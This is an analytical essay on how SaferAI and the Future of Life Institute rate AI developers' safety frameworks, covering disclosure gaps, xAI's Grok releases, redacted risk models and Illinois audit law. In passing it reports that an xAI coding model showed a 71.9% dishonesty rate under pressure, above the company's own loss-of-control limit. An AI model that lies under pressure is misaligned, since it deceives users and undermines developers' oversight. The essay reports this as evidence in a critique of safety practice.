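SaferAI could make its score harder to earn with text alone by requiring a worked example. To get a high mark on method, a developer would have to take one scenario that is safe to publish, such as payment fraud, and show how it led to a test and a threshold. A developer could still write the example only for the raters, but it would have to do the reasoning once, and outsiders could check whether its next system card used the test.

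## What can public documents not show?

The ratings are based almost entirely on what companies publish about themselves. Raters therefore can't distinguish a company that has no risk models from one that keeps them private, and they usually can't check whether a company does what it has promised.

### Missing practice or missing disclosure?

Four hypothetical developers have AI systems that could write letters for the fraud gang. Two have traced the gang's path, run the two-week test and calculated a threshold. One of these publishes the whole analysis, and the other publishes a single page about taking fraud seriously. The remaining two have done none of this work. One still publishes a long framework full of scenarios and thresholds that its staff never use, and the other publishes a single page.

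| | Full documentation | Sparse documentation |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong practice** | High score, deserved | Low score, too low |
| **Weak practice** | High score, too high | Low score, deserved |

A rating based on public documents can identify which developers publish explicit risk models, but safety depends on whether developers actually base their risk assessments on such models. A score that is too high is worse than one that is too low, because people may rely on safeguards that don't exist and can't discover the mistake from the documents. A company whose score is too low can usually fix it by publishing more.

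Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both errors but reply that their criteria cover practices a company ought to document publicly, so a low score means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. That is a fair judgment of a document meant to let outsiders hold a company to account, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the company's next model is dangerous.

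At least some of the gap is due to incomplete disclosure, since OpenAI and Meta gave details in their survey answers that are not in their frameworks. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the gap this explains.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reads far more than frameworks but has the same problem. Its example is the protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model. Companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting the weights, so FLI instead looks at how they assess their models' cybersecurity risks. That is a poor substitute, because a company can test carefully whether its model could break into other people's networks and still leave its own networks open to thieves.

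FLI also has to assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes. Journalists provide a partial check, and FLI credits them with revealing practices that companies hadn't disclosed. Selective reporting is probably a bigger problem than lying. For example, a company could run five tests and publish only the four with reassuring results, without saying anything false.

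### The release of Grok 4

Elon Musk presented xAI's model Grok 4 on the night of 9 July 2025 (Axios, *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"*, 2025). Eight days later, Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* that the company had published no system card with the model. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but Nolan found no published results.

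xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the date 20 August, six weeks after the launch. During those weeks, Grok 4 could have belonged in either cell of the table's right-hand column. Perhaps xAI had tested it thoroughly and was slow to write up the results, or perhaps it had done very little. The later card can't fully settle this, because a company can also run tests after a release.

Stelling and colleagues cite Grok 4 as a case where xAI did not follow through on its framework's commitment to share evaluation results. Although the framework was still a draft in July, a company that ignores its own draft gives outsiders little reason to trust the final version.

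Neither rater considered the missing card in its July 2025 edition. FLI had finished scoring in early July, before the launch. SaferAI published its scores on the day of Nolan's article, but it scores what companies write in their frameworks, so the missing card wouldn't have counted anyway. In the 2026 paper, xAI still gets 25% for its commitment to share evaluation results. That criterion makes up about 1% of the overall score, so a zero would have lowered xAI's total by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

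Next to the score, raters could list each firm commitment that has come due and mark it as kept, late, broken or impossible to check. xAI's entry for Grok 4 would be marked as six weeks late. Many entries for other companies would probably be marked as impossible to check, so readers could see how much of a good score they are taking on trust.

### A precise process can still be a poor one

A company's commitments may be badly designed even if it keeps all of them. SaferAI scores whether a framework contains a commitment, and Stelling and colleagues warn that they can't detect when one is badly designed. For example, a company might define a capability threshold clearly but set it too high to catch a dangerous model before release, or it might hire outside auditors who lack the expertise to find problems.

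In the fraud example, the developer calculated that its system would become unacceptable once operators could keep up six times as many conversations as they could by hand. If it had written "sixty times" instead, the threshold would be just as precise and easy to measure. But a system that allowed fifty times as many conversations would pass, although the expected extra loss would be $1.8 million, almost twice the developer's stated tolerance. SaferAI's criterion on whether risk modeling justifies the thresholds is the most likely to catch this mistake, but it is lightly weighted.

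SaferAI gave the framework of Naver, a South Korean internet company, 90% for how often the company will evaluate its models, but 4% for risk modeling. Naver earned the 90% by promising to evaluate its models every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. Frequent testing is good, but Naver has given outsiders almost no way to tell whether it is testing for the right things.

SaferAI's scorers judge quality to some extent. For example, they have to decide whether a company has strong grounds for leaving out a risk. But they can judge only the reasons the company has published. Stelling and colleagues say that assessing the processes themselves would require internal documents and data on whether safeguards work as intended.

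### What a framework-only score misses at xAI

SaferAI reads only frameworks because it wants to assess standing commitments and compare developers fairly. The drawback is clearest for xAI, whose system cards contain some information that reflects better on the company than its framework does and some that reflects worse.

xAI's August 2025 framework, which SaferAI scored, listed five critical steps toward a biological or chemical weapon but treated manipulation only as a model's tendency to deceive users. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) reports tests of three "dual-use" capabilities, meaning ones that people can use for good or harm: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cybersecurity; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation is a different danger from deceiving users, because a model that never deceives its own user could still help that user manipulate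 thousands of other people.

If xAI had already included harmful manipulation in its August framework, SaferAI might have given it 75% instead of 50% for covering known risks, the same score Google DeepMind got for covering all four broad areas. That would have raised xAI's risk identification score from 22% to 27% and its overall score by a little over a point.

Frameworks also change between ratings. On 30 December, two days before California's act took effect, xAI replaced the August version of its framework with the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which it says complies with that act. In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI says it assessed dual-use capabilities under this newer framework. SaferAI's March 2026 score therefore applies to a version that xAI had already replaced.

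The Grok 4 card also contains some of the reasoning that raters look for. In it, xAI explains that different risk scenarios involve different model behaviors. This is a first step toward deriving tests from scenarios, because it gives a reason to measure one behavior rather than another. A sentence in a system card couldn't have changed the 0% that SaferAI gave xAI for defining its risk modeling method.

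Reading the cards can also lower a reader's opinion of a company. Under the August framework, xAI's limit for loss of control was a dishonesty rate of 50% on MASK, a benchmark of whether models lie under pressure. About a week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model whose card reported a rate of 71.9%, according to the critical post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. xAI argued that this wasn't a serious concern because it didn't expect many people to use the model as a general-purpose assistant. It also judged the model less capable of dual-use tasks than Grok 4.

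xAI's argument is a small piece of risk modeling, since it depends on how dishonesty would lead to harm. It might hold for a person who asks a chatbot for medical advice. It is much weaker for loss of control, the risk that the limit was meant to cover, because a model that writes and runs code on its own has more opportunity to act against its developer than one that only answers questions. A risk scenario in the framework would have let xAI decide in advance whether coding models were exempt. SaferAI's score would be the same whether xAI kept to its limit or not.

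SaferAI's criteria would miss some tests even if SaferAI read the model cards. xAI's later *Grok 4.6 Model Card* has a section on mental health and on whether the model refuses requests related to self-harm. That section relates more closely to the deaths alleged in lawsuits against AI companies than anything in a framework built around catastrophes, but self-harm isn't among the risks SaferAI expects a framework to cover.

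A rater could keep two scores, one for the framework and one for the latest system card. The second would be harder to assign consistently, because cards vary so much in how detailed they are. But readers would know where to look if the two scores were far apart.

### Risk models that companies keep secret

A company may have good reasons not to publish a risk model in full. SaferAI allows for them by asking, in its criterion, for published risk models "with potentially dangerous information redacted".

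A redacted risk model can still be useful. Suppose the developer in the fraud example decided that its scenario would teach criminals too much. It could withhold how the gang finds out who pays the bills and how the gang moves the money. It could still publish that the path has four steps, that writing letters is the slowest, and that its AI system speeds up this step sixfold. A fraud investigator could then object that moving the money is slower than writing the letters, even though the published version wouldn't explain how to do either.

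The same criterion covers whether a company publishes its method, the experts it involved and a list of its scenarios. Security is a weaker reason to withhold most of this, because an attacker gains nothing from knowing, for example, that a company used an event tree. Some experts may need anonymity, and a list of scenarios could give an attacker ideas, but a company could instead describe the experts' fields and the general type of each scenario.

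SaferAI doesn't specify how much a company may withhold before it loses marks. Scorers have to judge this themselves, which is difficult because they can't tell whether redacted text hides a careful analysis or a poor one. Meta, which leaves out most of the steps in its scenarios, got 50%. Scorers can't raise that mark for steps nobody outside the company has seen, even if those steps are excellent.

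Someone trusted by both the company and the public would have to read the unredacted version and report on it. Governments or auditors could do this.

### Chinese developers

Public documents are even less reliable evidence when companies work under different systems. SaferAI mostly avoids this problem by scoring only companies that promised in Seoul to publish a framework and then did so. No Chinese developer has done both, so SaferAI has left them unscored rather than given them zero.

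FLI grades Chinese companies and gives its panel a summary of the regulations those companies work under. This is fairer than ignoring the regulations, because a company that must follow a state standard has less reason to publish a promise to do the same thing. A missing document is therefore weaker evidence that a company lacks the practice in China than in the United States.

Giving companies credit for regulation makes their grades harder to interpret. In its recommendations to Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, FLI writes that each company's rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". A national rule applies to all three, so credit for following it can't show which of them thinks hardest about how its models could cause harm. Differences in their grades must come from something else, such as transparency, where FLI places Z.ai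 ahead of its Chinese peers.

American and European companies now work under binding rules too. If panelists credit Z.ai for obeying Chinese rules, they should arguably credit OpenAI for obeying California's. FLI gives panelists the relevant provisions of both sets of rules but lets each one decide how to use them, so two panelists could treat the same situation differently.

One FLI reviewer described leaving the safety of highly advanced AI to government guidance as "complete passivity". The criticism seems right about risk models in particular. Regulators can list the risks that every company must consider, but the developer knows best what its new model can do and has to work out which scenarios have become more likely. The same is true of an American company that copies its list of risks from the law.

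Tests allow a better comparison than documents do. Outsiders can give a Chinese and an American model the same tasks, and FLI found that Alibaba Cloud's results on safety benchmarks were stronger than expected. Such tests show how the models behave, but not whether either company had a good reason for choosing its own tests.

### Do better scores predict fewer incidents?

The ratings would be more valuable if high-scoring companies had fewer incidents or assessed their risks more accurately. Stelling and colleagues write that raising the typical framework to the level of the best existing practices could substantially improve safety, "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction". That assumption is plausible, since it is hard to prevent a harm nobody has thought through, but they don't test it. Readers therefore can't tell from the scores how much safer a company with 34% is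 than one with 18%.

A simple count of incidents could be badly misleading. FLI reports a growing number of wrongful-death claims against companies including OpenAI and Google, whose AI divisions rank second and third in its index. Both have far more users than Mistral, which ranks last. A study that ignored this difference might wrongly conclude that better risk management causes deaths.

FLI's overall grade would also be a poor choice for such a study. Since 2026 it has included an indicator for major safety incidents, so companies that had them would tend to have lower grades even if nothing else in the index predicted incidents. A researcher would have to use older grades or only the Safety Frameworks grades.

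The small number of companies is another obstacle. With nine companies, the correlation between a ranking by score and a ranking by incidents would need to be about 0.7 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Frameworks also mostly concern catastrophes, which are so rare that researchers would have to count smaller incidents and hope that the same practices prevent both.

It would be easier to study whether high-scoring companies make better assessments. Researchers could compare the conclusions companies publish before a release, such as that a model can't help a beginner with a certain kind of attack, with what outside testers find over the next six months. Each company releases several models a year and draws several conclusions about each, so researchers would soon have dozens of cases instead of nine. If companies with detailed risk models were wrong less often, the case for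 scoring risk models would be much stronger.

### What could auditors add?

Auditors could look at what companies don't publish. Some companies already plan for such audits, but SaferAI gave seven of the twelve frameworks 10% or less for involving external auditors. Illinois has now made audits compulsory through Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). New York had passed a similar requirement but dropped it after months of negotiations strongly influenced by industry.

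The audits haven't started. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must be audited every year starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. As in California, "large" means annual revenue above $500 million. Capitol News Illinois reported that lawmakers had moved the date back from 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the act as the third of its kind, after California's and New York's, and the audit as one of its most notable additions.

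The federal government might still challenge the act. President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force against state AI laws that are more than "minimally burdensome". In June 2026, shortly before Pritzker signed, AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* noted no sign that the White House had sued a state over such a law.

Under the act, the developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes material deviations and the reasons for them, and assesses internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. A developer that skips the audit or breaks its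 own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation.

An audit would answer some of the questions that raters can't. An auditor could ask to see the threat models that OpenAI promises to maintain, and the records of their internal approval. If xAI released another model above one of its own limits, an auditor could treat that as a material deviation and would then have to report xAI's explanation. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so raters would have somewhat more reason to assume that official reports are truthful.

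Under Illinois SB 315, auditors check whether a company complies with the act's framework and reporting rules. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) suggests that AI audits will involve verifying how well safeguards work, but the act requires less than that. Risk models aren't among the ten subjects that a framework must cover, so an auditor has no risk modeling to check unless the company has promised it. Even then, the company could pass with a poor risk model. An audit could reveal that a company doesn't do what it has written, but it might not reveal a threshold set at sixty times when six would be right.

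It is also unclear who will do the audits. Representative Didech, the bill's sponsor in the House, said that both small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do them. The act requires auditors to have access to people with technical expertise in the safety of advanced models. That expertise should be enough to find out whether a company ran a test, but auditors would also need a biologist to judge a scenario for a biological attack.

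The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. The act prohibits either from having a financial interest in the other and prohibits payment that depends on the audit's result, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Audits are annual, but developers release models every few months, so many of the models an auditor examines will already be in use.

Illinois could make the audits much more informative about risk models by also requiring the auditor to pick a scenario from the company's unredacted risk model, have an independent expert in the relevant field review it, and trace it to a test and a threshold. The auditor could leave the scenario out of the public report and state only whether the expert found a serious gap and whether the threshold followed from the analysis.
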